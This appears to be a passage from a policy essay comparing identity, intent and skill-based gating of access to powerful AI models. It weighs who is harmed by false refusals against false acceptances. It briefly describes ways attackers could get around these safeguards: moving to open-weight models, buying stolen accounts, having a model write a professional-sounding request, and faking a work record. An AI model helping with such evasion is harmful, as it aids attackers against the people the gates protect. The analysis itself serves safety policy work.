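Deterrence also still works in part. An attacker who moves from a closed model to an open-weight one accepts a less capable model to avoid leaving a name, and investigators can learn from the attackers who don't move. Some evidently stay, since Anthropic banned the 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' study over a year when open-weight models were freely available. A skilled criminal is probably more likely to switch than an opportunist who already has a chatbot subscription.

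### Who bears the cost of error

Under all three approaches, a false acceptance mostly harms people who never used the model, such as the patients of a hospital that a criminal has broken into. False refusals affect different people under each approach.

Under identity gating, mistaken refusals fall on people with weak documents, no institution or an address in the wrong country, and one refusal can shut a person out of a whole category of help. Users may also lose access through the company's own mistakes. OpenAI apologised for a fault that removed some individuals' Blue access, but told them to reapply under its current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. If the new verification fails, its support staff can't explain which checks produced the result.

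A mistaken refusal by an intent gate usually does a user less harm than a mistake by the other two approaches, because the next request may succeed. But a virologist or penetration tester may be wrongly refused every working day. When users must prove their skill, nearly all the harm falls on beginners and on experts who can't afford the exam. Removing an ability from the model harms everyone who would have used it well, including people who never learn that the model could have helped.

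As AI narrows the skill gap, requiring users to prove their skill loses most of its justification. The extremist who fails the exam will need less skill to do harm with another available model, and the exam will turn away more beginners who could have done useful work with a model's help.

Intent gating will weaken in a different way, because a novice attacker who can't imitate a professional's request could have an open-weight model write one. Wording would then be nearly worthless as evidence. A long record of honest work should remain informative for longer, but an attacker could build one without doing the work if an AI agent can repair software for months at little cost.

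Identity gating doesn't depend on a difference in skill, so the narrowing gap doesn't weaken it directly. But more people will have a reason to get around it. A powerful model used to be of little use to someone who couldn't act on its answers, so such a person had no reason to pay much for a stolen account. Once the model can do the whole job, an untrained extremist has as much reason to buy one as a skilled criminal does.
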